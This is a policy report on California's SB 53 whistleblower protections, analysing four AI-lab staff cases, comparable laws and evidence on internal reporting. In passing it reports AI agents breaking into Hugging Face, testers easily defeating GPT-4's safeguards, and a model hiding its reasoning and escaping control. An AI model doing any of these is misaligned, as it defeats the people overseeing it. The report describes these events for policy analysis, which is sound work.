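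Large developers must also give covered employees a reasonable way to report anonymously inside the company. The company must give whoever made a report monthly updates on its investigation and any action taken. It must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company can choose whether to share it with that person.

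In 2026, two OpenAI employees emailed executives about weak monitoring, and there was no sign that the board heard of it. If the employees had used the anonymous channel and their concern had qualified, the company would have had to include both the warning and its response in the quarterly report to directors.

An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause for that belief to be protected from retaliation. LawAI notes that someone with an honest but poorly supported worry could therefore use the channel correctly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under this section if the company punished them.

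### Remedies and the burden of proof

Under SB 53, a developer may not make or enforce a contract that prevents covered employees from making protected reports, and must tell them about their rights. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and, if they win, ask the court to make the company pay their legal fees.

The employee must first show that the report was probably a contributing factor in the punishment. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. This is a much higher standard than "more likely than not".

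A month after an engineer reports a danger, her company might dismiss her for copying a confidential file. If the judge finds that her report probably contributed to the decision, she wins, even if the judge also finds that the company would probably have dismissed her for the file anyway. The company has to prove its defence to a higher standard than "probably". It might do so with records showing that it had dismissed everyone else who copied such a file.

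A court can also grant a temporary order before trial if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law. The court must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees, and the order stays in force during an appeal. This could matter a great deal to a researcher whose knowledge of unreleased models would be out of date by the time of a trial.

LawAI puts the maximum fine for retaliation at $10,000 per violation, compared with $1 million for breaches of SB 53's other rules. A lawsuit is a greater deterrent than the fine, since a senior researcher's lost pay and shares could be worth millions.

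### What the ban on false statements does for candour

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers must also publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit such risks, and may not mislead anyone about whether they are following it. The penalties apply to large developers, and only the attorney general can sue for them.

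The ban exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so good faith alone is not a defence. Altman testified in 2026 that he had not been trying to deceive OpenAI's board, but a company could break this rule if its chief executive sincerely repeated a claim about its safeguards that he should have checked.

Any employee can report a false statement that breaches the ban, because the statement violates state law and the general whistleblower statute protects people who report violations. For example, a press officer who knows that a published claim about monitoring is untrue can go to the attorney general without proving that safety is part of her job. LawAI considers this a significant gain because employees previously had no clear legal protection for correcting their companies' statements about their safety frameworks.

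The ban is much less useful to a board whose executives are not keeping it properly informed. It applies to the developer, not to its executives personally, and a court might well decide that a chief executive who misleads the company's directors is not making a statement on the company's behalf. Helen Toner's allegation that Altman misinformed directors about OpenAI's safety processes concerns a subject the ban covers, but the ban may not apply to statements made to directors. Her complaints about the launch of ChatGPT and the ownership of the Startup Fund do not concern catastrophic risk, so directors with similar complaints would still have to rely on an executive's duty to inform them under Delaware law.

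### How four people would have fared

Of the four people below, only Tomek Korbak lost his job after SB 53 took effect. For the other three, the question is whether the law would have protected them if it had been in force. No court has interpreted these provisions in a comparable case, so the answers are estimates.

| | Covered employee? | Protected subject? | Permitted recipient? | Reasonable cause? |
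|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | Probably | Almost certainly not | Probably, since directors oversee officers | Arguable: he had screenshots but checked little |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Unclear, and he had left when he went public | Probably not | No, he addressed the public | Unclear, since he gave few specifics |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Probably | Unclear | Managers yes, directors unclear, outside researchers no | Probably, on security lapses |
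| Tomek Korbak | Very probably | Arguable | Managers yes, METR no | Probably, on monitoring |

#### Sutskever

Sutskever helped lead a team that worked on controlling very capable AI, so he was probably a covered employee. His role as a director would not have helped him, because the final text protects only employees. But his case would have failed because of the memo's subject. The memo accused Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another, and even its section on a safety review of GPT-4 Turbo did not describe a danger that might kill dozens of people.

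The general statute would have been little better, because it protects reports of violations of statutes, rules and regulations, and an executive's duty of candour to a board comes mostly from court decisions. California's hotline accepts calls about breaches of fiduciary responsibility to shareholders, investors or employees, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators. But calling the hotline does not by itself protect the caller from dismissal.

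#### Kokotajlo

Kokotajlo's work as a governance researcher might have counted as assessing risk. But he resigned because he lost confidence in OpenAI's approach to artificial general intelligence, which is a broad judgement rather than a report of a specific danger. He then made his criticism public, which SB 53 does not protect.

Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. OpenAI threatened his equity because he refused to sign a release, not because he had reported anything, so he would have struggled to call it retaliation under SB 53. The law's ban on restrictive contracts would not clearly have helped either, because it protects reports to the listed recipients, and OpenAI's 2024 release already let people give information to government agencies. A company could apparently still ask departing staff not to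 criticise it in public.

The law would have protected Kokotajlo if he had reported a specific catastrophic danger to the attorney general while still employed, and OpenAI had then tried to take his equity because of the report.

#### Aschenbrenner

Aschenbrenner's memo warned that foreign governments could steal OpenAI's secrets and model weights. Theft alone is not a catastrophic risk under SB 53, so he would have needed to show how it could lead to one, for instance by giving the thieves expert help with a biological weapon. That would have been hard to argue about OpenAI's models in 2023, and harder still about stolen research ideas. Today he would have an easier route, because large developers must describe in their frameworks how they protect unreleased weights, and an employee can report that the company is not doing what it described.

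He showed the memo to senior leaders first, and any who had authority over him would have been permitted recipients. It is less clear whether the directors he wrote to next would have qualified. The document he sent to three outside researchers would not have been protected.

If he overcame those obstacles, his evidence of retaliation would be unusually good, because he says OpenAI gave the memo as its reason for dismissing him. *OpenAI #8*, a commentary on his account by the blogger thezvi, adds that interviewers asked him before his dismissal about his team's loyalty to the company. A court that believed him would probably find that the memo contributed to the dismissal. OpenAI, which disputes his account, would then have to prove that it would have dismissed him for sharing the document anyway, and the reason he says it gave would contradict that.

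#### Korbak

Of the four, Korbak most clearly qualifies as a covered employee, because he worked on safety strategy and monitoring. But he says OpenAI dismissed him over his contact with METR, which was neither a government authority nor one of his superiors. Neither SB 53 nor the general statute protects reports to a private organisation, even one the company has asked to investigate.

Korbak would have a better argument based on what he told people inside OpenAI. He had campaigned there to keep its models monitorable, and a model that can hide its reasoning may be more likely to escape its developer's control. He would have to show that he had warned someone with authority over him, or a covered colleague with authority to address the problem, about a specific and substantial danger of that kind. A general preference for more readable models would not be enough.

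If Korbak could also show that those warnings contributed to his dismissal, which OpenAI denies, the company would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him solely for his contacts with METR. Nobody can responsibly predict the result, because what he said, to whom, and which rule he allegedly broke are still unknown.

### Did the legislature narrow the law too much?

Early drafts of SB 53 protected employees, contractors, board members and corporate officers. Amendments in early September 2025 limited protection to employees with responsibility for critical safety incidents, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025). Legislators also added the exception for reasonable, good-faith statements, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed a requirement for independent audits.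 When reporters asked Wiener why the bill had changed so late, he said he could not recall the details.

The critics have a good case that the law protects too few people. Newsom's own expert group had recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties. Margaux Ewen of The Signals Network, which supports technology whistleblowers, told San Francisco Public Press that the broadest scope protects both those who speak up and those affected by the technology. Outside testers may be the first to see a model do something dangerous, and a company can end their contracts more easily than it can dismiss an employee. The newspaper also found that federal laws for aviation, cars and railways protect contractors and allow reports of much smaller hazards.

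Employees can report a danger that has not yet caused harm, as long as it could lead to a catastrophe. The newspaper therefore goes too far when it suggests that they are generally unprotected until someone has been hurt. Three of the four critical safety incidents involve harm, but that list mainly determines which jobs qualify for protection. Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy said a whistleblower would need a "crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause. The threshold is high, but the law requires reasonable cause rather than proof.

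Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise. He told San Francisco Public Press that if too many people had these protections, more of them might use them unfairly against companies, and that developers had legitimate worries about trade secrets. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations argued that existing law was enough and drew a clear line by protecting reports of illegal conduct. They wrote that "specific and substantial danger" was too subjective, especially in research, where experts disagree about what is risky.

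The argument about secrets is weak when the report goes to the attorney general. Such reports are exempt from California's public records law, and officials must give strong consideration to trade secrets and security before sharing them. A contractor who reported a dangerous model to the attorney general would expose no more secrets than an employee would.

The concern about weak claims is more reasonable. Someone who expects to be dismissed for poor work could report a vague danger first and then sue. But legislators had already dealt with much of this problem by requiring reasonable cause and setting a high threshold for harm. They could have protected contractors under the same limits.

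The business groups also cited the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act as already protecting people who report dangers to public safety. The Act mainly protects people at publicly traded companies who report fraud or violations of securities rules. Anthropic's staff gained that protection when the company listed its shares in November 2026, but it would cover a safety concern only if the company had also misled investors.

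### How other laws compare

| Law | Who is protected | What they can report | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, main whistleblower section | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Catastrophic dangers and violations of SB 53 | In force |
| California Labor Code section 1102.5 | All employees | Violations of law | In force |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (federal) | Current and former employees and contractors | Violations of federal law, serious dangers and security lapses involving AI | Apparently still a bill |
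| New York's labour law, alongside the RAISE Act | Current and former employees and contractors | Violations of law and specific dangers to public health or safety | Labour law in force; RAISE Act due to take effect in January 2027 |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Current and former workers, contractors, directors and others | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | In force; cover for the AI Act was due from August 2026 |

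Most Californian employees would rely on Section 1102.5. It protects reports to government agencies, managers and colleagues who can investigate, and testimony to public bodies conducting an inquiry. But it covers reports of lawbreaking, and many dangerous decisions about AI are legal. SB 53 partly solves this by turning some safety promises into legal duties. If a large developer skips a test that its published framework requires, any employee can report that as a violation without having to estimate how many people might die.

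Senator Charles Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties, but it does not appear to have become law. The bill would protect employees who report a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger from AI, with no minimum number of deaths. It would also protect those who report security lapses that might let a foreign entity steal the technology, which is almost exactly what Aschenbrenner's memo warned about. Employees could take their concerns to Congress as well as to regulators and managers.

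New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, signed in December 2025, imposes safety and reporting duties on large developers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described an earlier version as having its own protections for employees and contractors. San Francisco Public Press reported that by the time of signing, New York was relying on its existing labour law instead. Whistleblowers may be no worse off, because the labour law covers a danger to even one person, according to LawAI. Illinois has also adopted a framework inspired by SB 53, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a guide to implementing the Californian law.

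In November 2025 the EU's AI Office, which oversees the most general AI models, opened a channel for anonymous reports of suspected breaches of the AI Act. A separate law, the Whistleblower Directive, protects whistleblowers from retaliation, along with relatives who might suffer for a report. LawAI considers the protection of relatives important in the San Francisco area, where both partners in a couple often work in AI. The directive also allows people to go public if proper channels fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. An engineer in San Francisco could probably send the AI Office a report, but would find it hard to use a European law to challenge a dismissal in California.

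### Use of SB 53 so far

No publicly known case has used SB 53's whistleblower section to challenge retaliation. In June 2026 a former xAI engineer sued in a California court, alleging that the company fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about its chatbot Grok, including safety and discriminatory bias (Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*). It is unclear whether he relies on SB 53. Bias would not normally be a catastrophic risk, so section 1102.5 might suit parts of his claim better.

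The law's limits became more obvious after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The incident fell outside SB 53's disclosure rules, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). In August OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California to extend it to models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor those models for serious incidents. The change would also let employees blow the whistle on a company that failed to monitor them.

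The federal government could weaken SB 53. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the US attorney general to challenge state AI regulations in court, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

Beginning January 1, 2027, California's attorney general must send the governor and the legislature an annual summary of whistleblower reports under SB 53, with the details anonymised and combined. The summary will include only reports from covered employees that the attorney general has reviewed, so it will leave out warnings that stayed inside a company and reports from other staff under section 1102.5.

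## How often internal reports work: evidence from other industries and from AI staff

Nobody outside the AI companies knows what share of their employees' warnings lead to action, or how often the people who give them suffer for it. The cases that reach newspapers and courts cannot be used to estimate those rates, because most concerns never get that far. Researchers have better figures on corporate fraud and workplace hotlines, and a small amount of survey evidence from AI staff.

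### What public cases leave out

Suppose employees at AI companies raise 100 concerns in a year. Managers settle 90 quietly and punish nobody. The other 10 become public, and employees are dismissed over 8 of those. Someone who knows only the public cases will conclude that 80 per cent of people who raise concerns lose their jobs, but the true figure is 8 per cent.

That result assumes that the quiet cases went well. Some concerns stay private because the employee gave up, or left with a settlement and a confidentiality agreement. If 45 of the 90 quiet concerns had also ended in dismissal, the true figure would be 53 per cent, but newspaper readers would still see 80 per cent. Public cases therefore can't show whether companies usually treat their critics well or badly.

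Successes have the same problem. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, found that the company involved changed something in all six of its named cases, which include those of Daniel Kokotajlo, Shane Jones and Timnit Gebru. But AIWI chose those six and 16 anonymous cases from more than 70 it reviewed, and people tend to remember a whistleblower because something changed.

Publicity can make speaking up look more dangerous than it usually is, but self-selection makes it look safer than it would have been for employees who kept quiet. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, the economists Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) point out that people who come forward presumably expected to gain more than they lost. Those with the most to lose kept quiet, so known whistleblowers probably lost less than an average colleague would have.

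### Who exposes corporate fraud

Dyck and colleagues studied 216 alleged frauds at US companies with more than $750 million in assets between 1996 and 2004. They started with 2,171 stockholder lawsuits and removed those against smaller or foreign companies, those that judges had dismissed, and those that settled for less than $3 million. They then read about 800 news articles on each remaining case to identify who first revealed the alleged fraud.

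The companies' own directors and managers revealed about a third of the frauds. Of the 152 that someone else exposed, employees exposed 17 per cent, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed 14.5 per cent, journalists and industry regulators 13 per cent each, auditors 10.5 per cent and the SEC only 7 per cent. Employees come across evidence in their ordinary work, whereas a securities regulator has to look for it.

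The study credits only whoever set off the public scandal. At the energy company Enron, that was the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal, not Sherron Watkins, the executive who later became famous for her internal warning. The study would not count an employee whose memo managers ignored. It would also miss one whose memo led managers to stop a fraud early, because the public would never have heard of it. The study is therefore good evidence that employees matter when internal controls fail, but it doesn't measure how often internal reports succeed.

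The paper is better known for its finding that 82 per cent of employee whistleblowers whose names became public said they had lost their jobs, quit under duress or had their responsibilities significantly altered. A lawyer for James Bingham, who exposed accounting fraud at Xerox, said Bingham would "never get a job in Corporate America again".

The 82 per cent figure is based on only 17 employees. The study has 27 employee cases, but in 37 per cent of them the whistleblower hid their identity. (The paper's introduction gives 45 per cent, which fits its other figures less well.) Of the 17 who were named, 14 reported some form of punishment, so one case more or less would change the result by about six percentage points. All 17 had also helped to expose a scandal at a large company, which puts them in a very different position from an employee who asks a manager about a missing safety test.

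*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) found somewhat less retaliation. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, covering 15 industries and the years 1978 to 2020. Seventeen of the 30 suffered retaliation and another three may have, or 57 to 67 per cent. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43 to 57 per cent and helped those of 17 to 30 per cent. Beri and Baker acknowledge that their lists favour famous people who got their information out. Both studies rely on cases that became news, so their rough agreement does little to confirm either figure.

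Their data on whom whistleblowers told, and in what order, is more useful. Half of the 30 whistleblowers first told someone inside the organisation, but by their last report at least 83 per cent had gone outside it. AIWI cites a similar figure from the SEC's 2021 report to Congress, which said that three-quarters of the SEC's whistleblower award recipients had first tried to raise the matter internally.

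These figures show that whistleblowers don't typically go straight to the authorities or the press. But we can't infer from them that internal reports usually fail, because an employee whose manager fixed the problem had no reason to contact the SEC and so could not appear among its award winners.

### What hotline records add

The best evidence on ordinary internal reports comes from *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020), which analysed nearly two million of them from more than 1,000 publicly traded US companies. The data include reports that never became public, which avoids much of the selection bias in studying only famous cases.

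Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* describes a comparison of companies by how actively staff and managers used the whistleblowing hotline, based on how many employees reported, how much information they gave and how often management followed up. NAVEX Global (2018) reported that an increase in use of one standard deviation, a measure of how much companies typically differ from the average, was associated with 6.9 per cent fewer lawsuits and 20.4 per cent lower settlement amounts over three years. That is the difference between 100 lawsuits settled for $10 million and about 93 settled for just under $8 million.

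Stubben and Welch (2018), in *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, argue that a high number of internal reports is better understood as a sign that management is trying to deal with problems early. Many executives had told the researchers that their goal was to receive no reports. A company can easily achieve this by not telling employees about the hotline, or by making them uncomfortable about using it.

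That is plausible, but the study shows only a correlation. Companies with busier hotlines were also older and more profitable, and a well-run company might both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits for other reasons. The data came from NAVEX, which sells hotlines and so has a commercial interest in the result. The finding may still be right, but it would be more convincing if someone repeated it with data from another source.

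A bigger limitation for anyone interested in AI is that the largest group of reports concerned human resources, according to JD Supra's *Report on Whistleblower Reporting*, a summary based on interviews with Welch. A company that handles harassment complaints well may face fewer lawsuits from its staff, but it would not necessarily listen to a researcher who wanted to delay a profitable product.

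A company-wide average also doesn't show what happened to individuals. A company could face fewer lawsuits because it fixed problems, while some of the people who reported them still lost promotions.

### Whether money brings people forward

Under the US False Claims Act, someone who exposes a fraud against the federal government can receive 15 to 30 per cent of the money it recovers. Health care companies do a lot of business with the government, so their employees are more likely to qualify. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care but only 14 per cent in other industries. In three settled cases, the whistleblowers received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million.

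The researchers tested other explanations. Employees in regulated industries were not generally more likely to expose fraud, and the difference remained after the researchers accounted for the number of management layers in each industry. Weak lawsuits were also less common in health care than elsewhere, which is evidence against the fear that rewards mainly attract false accusations. The size of the effect is uncertain, however, because there were only 27 employee cases.

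They found no evidence that the protection against retaliation in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 had made employees more likely to come forward. Their data ended only two years later, so this is a weak test. But it suggests that the right to sue an employer may not be enough to persuade someone to come forward if they expect to lose their career.

Beri and Baker also cite a 2023 review of laboratory experiments, which found that money made people more likely to report wrongdoing, although studies disagreed about whether it weakened moral motives. At least 26 of the 30 whistleblowers they studied appeared to have a moral motive, but only four used a legal procedure that could have paid them. The cases therefore give little idea of how many more people would have spoken up if money had been available.

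Beri and Baker recommend that the government create an AI whistleblower office and pay informants a share of any penalty. The SEC pays 10 to 30 per cent. At that rate, the highest fine under California's SB 53, $1 million, would yield at most $300,000, while Kokotajlo stood to lose nearly $2 million in equity. Because AI staff may be giving up unusually lucrative careers, Beri and Baker suggest a higher percentage unless the penalties are very large.

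An office that paid rewards would also need enough people to sort the tips. The SEC received about 24,980 in its 2024 financial year, and critics say its team of 30 to 50 people is far too small. It gave awards to 47 whistleblowers that year, or about one for every 530 tips. That ratio gives a rough idea of how much sorting is involved, but it isn't a success rate, because awards can take years and the SEC pays them only after large penalties.

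### What AI staff say

The most relevant survey of AI staff is by AIWI. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, described the results while the survey was still open, in *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. AIWI had shared a separate link for each AI company through its network and later added a public invitation. It did not collect names or contact details.

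| Subject | What respondents said |
|---|---|
| Whether the government would understand a concern and act on it | None was confident |
| Their own ability to judge how serious a risk is | About half had low confidence |
| Their company's whistleblowing policy | 55 per cent worked at a company that says it has one but did not know about it |
| Organisations that support whistleblowers | More than 90 per cent could not name any |
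| Whether companies should publish their policies | All were in favour |

Every respondent answered the question about government with either "Not Confident At All" or "Not Very Confident", according to Ganz and Koch in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*. But Koch did not say in the interview how many people responded, and he mentioned a "limited sample size" when discussing a difference between junior and senior staff.

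If 10 randomly chosen employees all lack confidence in the government, up to 26 per cent of their colleagues could still have it, at the usual 95 per cent level of certainty. With 100 employees, the upper limit would be about 3 per cent. AIWI's respondents were not a random sample, and people who answer a survey from a whistleblowing organisation are probably more worried than average about speaking up.

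The finding about support organisations is harder to explain that way. Hardly any respondents could name one, even though the survey was spread partly through AIWI's own network and so should have reached more people than usual who knew of such groups. The rest of the workforce may know even less.

Some respondents explained their distrust. One expected "subtle, indirect consequences" from using official channels, not dismissal. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025) reported in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* that another thought anonymous disclosure to journalists might work best for urgent concerns but would have preferred a more structured channel. A former insider told AIWI that managers at one company automatically learned when someone took the training on internal whistleblowing. Even asking how to report a concern could therefore attract attention.

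Staff gave these answers before Anthropic had published any of its policy, before SB 53 took effect, and before the EU's AI Office opened its reporting channel. California's attorney general has since announced plans to hire an AI expert, according to Ganz and Koch. Staff may now have slightly more reason to trust the government, but no newer figures exist to confirm it.

In 2026 AIWI invited staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to take a new survey, developed with Coventry University. It covers the concerns staff might raise, how their companies evaluate those concerns, the channels for raising them and the barriers to speaking up. It includes trivial questions that only insiders should be able to answer, to identify impostors. AIWI plans to publish a report but will not compare or rank the companies, so the results may not show which one listens best to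 its staff.

Getting honest answers will be difficult. Respondents don't have to name their employer, which protects them but makes the results harder to interpret. AIWI promises to collect no metadata but also says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. A cautious employee might notice this contradiction and abandon the survey.

Other research suggests that fear is only part of the problem. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) describes interviews with AI and software engineers in several industries. The engineers could readily identify risks such as unfair automated decisions, but many lacked the authority, incentives or organisational support to act on them. Interviews cannot establish how common this problem is, and most of these engineers probably do not work on the most advanced models. But protection from retaliation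 would not fix the problem, because someone can safely report a concern and still have no power over the decision.

### How far the comparison with fraud goes

Fraud breaks a known rule, investigators can compare a company's accounts with its bank records, and a settlement gives at least a rough measure of the harm. Researchers can therefore sort strong accusations from weak ones afterward, as Dyck and colleagues did with their $3 million threshold.

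Many warnings about AI have no such test. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, was one of roughly two dozen outsiders who tested GPT-4 for OpenAI in late 2022, before its release. By his account, OpenAI gave the testers a version that was supposed to refuse harmful requests, and they found its safeguards trivially easy to defeat. He worried that the models were improving much faster than OpenAI's ability to control them, though he did not think GPT-4 itself would do irreversible damage.

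Labenz was unsure how serious this was, so he consulted friends who worked on AI safety and then spoke to one of OpenAI's directors. The director was confident of getting access to GPT-4 but had apparently not used it. OpenAI then removed Labenz from the testing programme, saying he had talked to outsiders, which he admits.

It is hard to say whether his warning was right. A sceptic could call it a false alarm, because GPT-4 caused no catastrophe. Labenz could answer that he had warned about a trend, and that OpenAI's testing later became far more thorough, as he acknowledged in 2025. Nobody can tell whether his report contributed to that improvement. A researcher running a study like Dyck and colleagues' would have no obvious way to classify his case.

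The law also makes the comparison with fraud difficult. Wilson and colleagues point out that if an AI company had made no public safety commitments, its employees could not easily use the laws that protect financial whistleblowers, because the company would have broken no promise to investors. Rewards have the same weakness, since they are a share of a penalty and there is no penalty unless someone has broken a rule.

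Some findings from other industries probably apply to AI labs. Employees see evidence that outsiders miss, and this advantage may be larger in AI because few outsiders can examine an unreleased model. People also tend to try internal channels before external ones, and AIWI found the same pattern among its six named whistleblowers. The hotline evidence gives a board some reason to worry if it never hears a complaint.

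The numbers do not apply directly to AI labs. Koch estimated that only a few thousand people in the world are in a position to notice the most serious problems, and thought that perhaps dozens might ever become whistleblowers. With so small a group, two or three unusual cases could change any percentage. In small teams, a manager may also be able to guess from the subject alone who sent an anonymous report.

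AI companies also have unusually good tools for identifying who made a report. According to AIWI, insiders disclosed in February 2026 that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT that could search staff messages, emails and documents, and had used it to identify who had seen information that later appeared in the press. A company may legitimately trace leaks, but staff who know about the tool may doubt that any report is anonymous.

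Aviation may be a closer comparison than fraud, because aviation workers, like AI staff, warn about accidents that have not happened. US law protects aviation workers who report safety violations and lets them refuse work that they reasonably believe breaks safety rules. But the law has worked slowly. Wilson and colleagues recount that the Department of Labor took nearly four years to investigate a retaliation complaint by John Barnett, who had raised concerns at Boeing. AI companies can release several generations of models in that time.

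Several Boeing employees each noticed hazards without knowing about one another, so none could describe the whole problem and the company could dismiss their complaints one at a time. AI companies could easily repeat this, because they often keep projects secret even from their own staff. If three researchers on separate teams each tell their manager about a small failure in monitoring, every manager may reasonably decide it can wait. Someone who received all three reports might stop the release.
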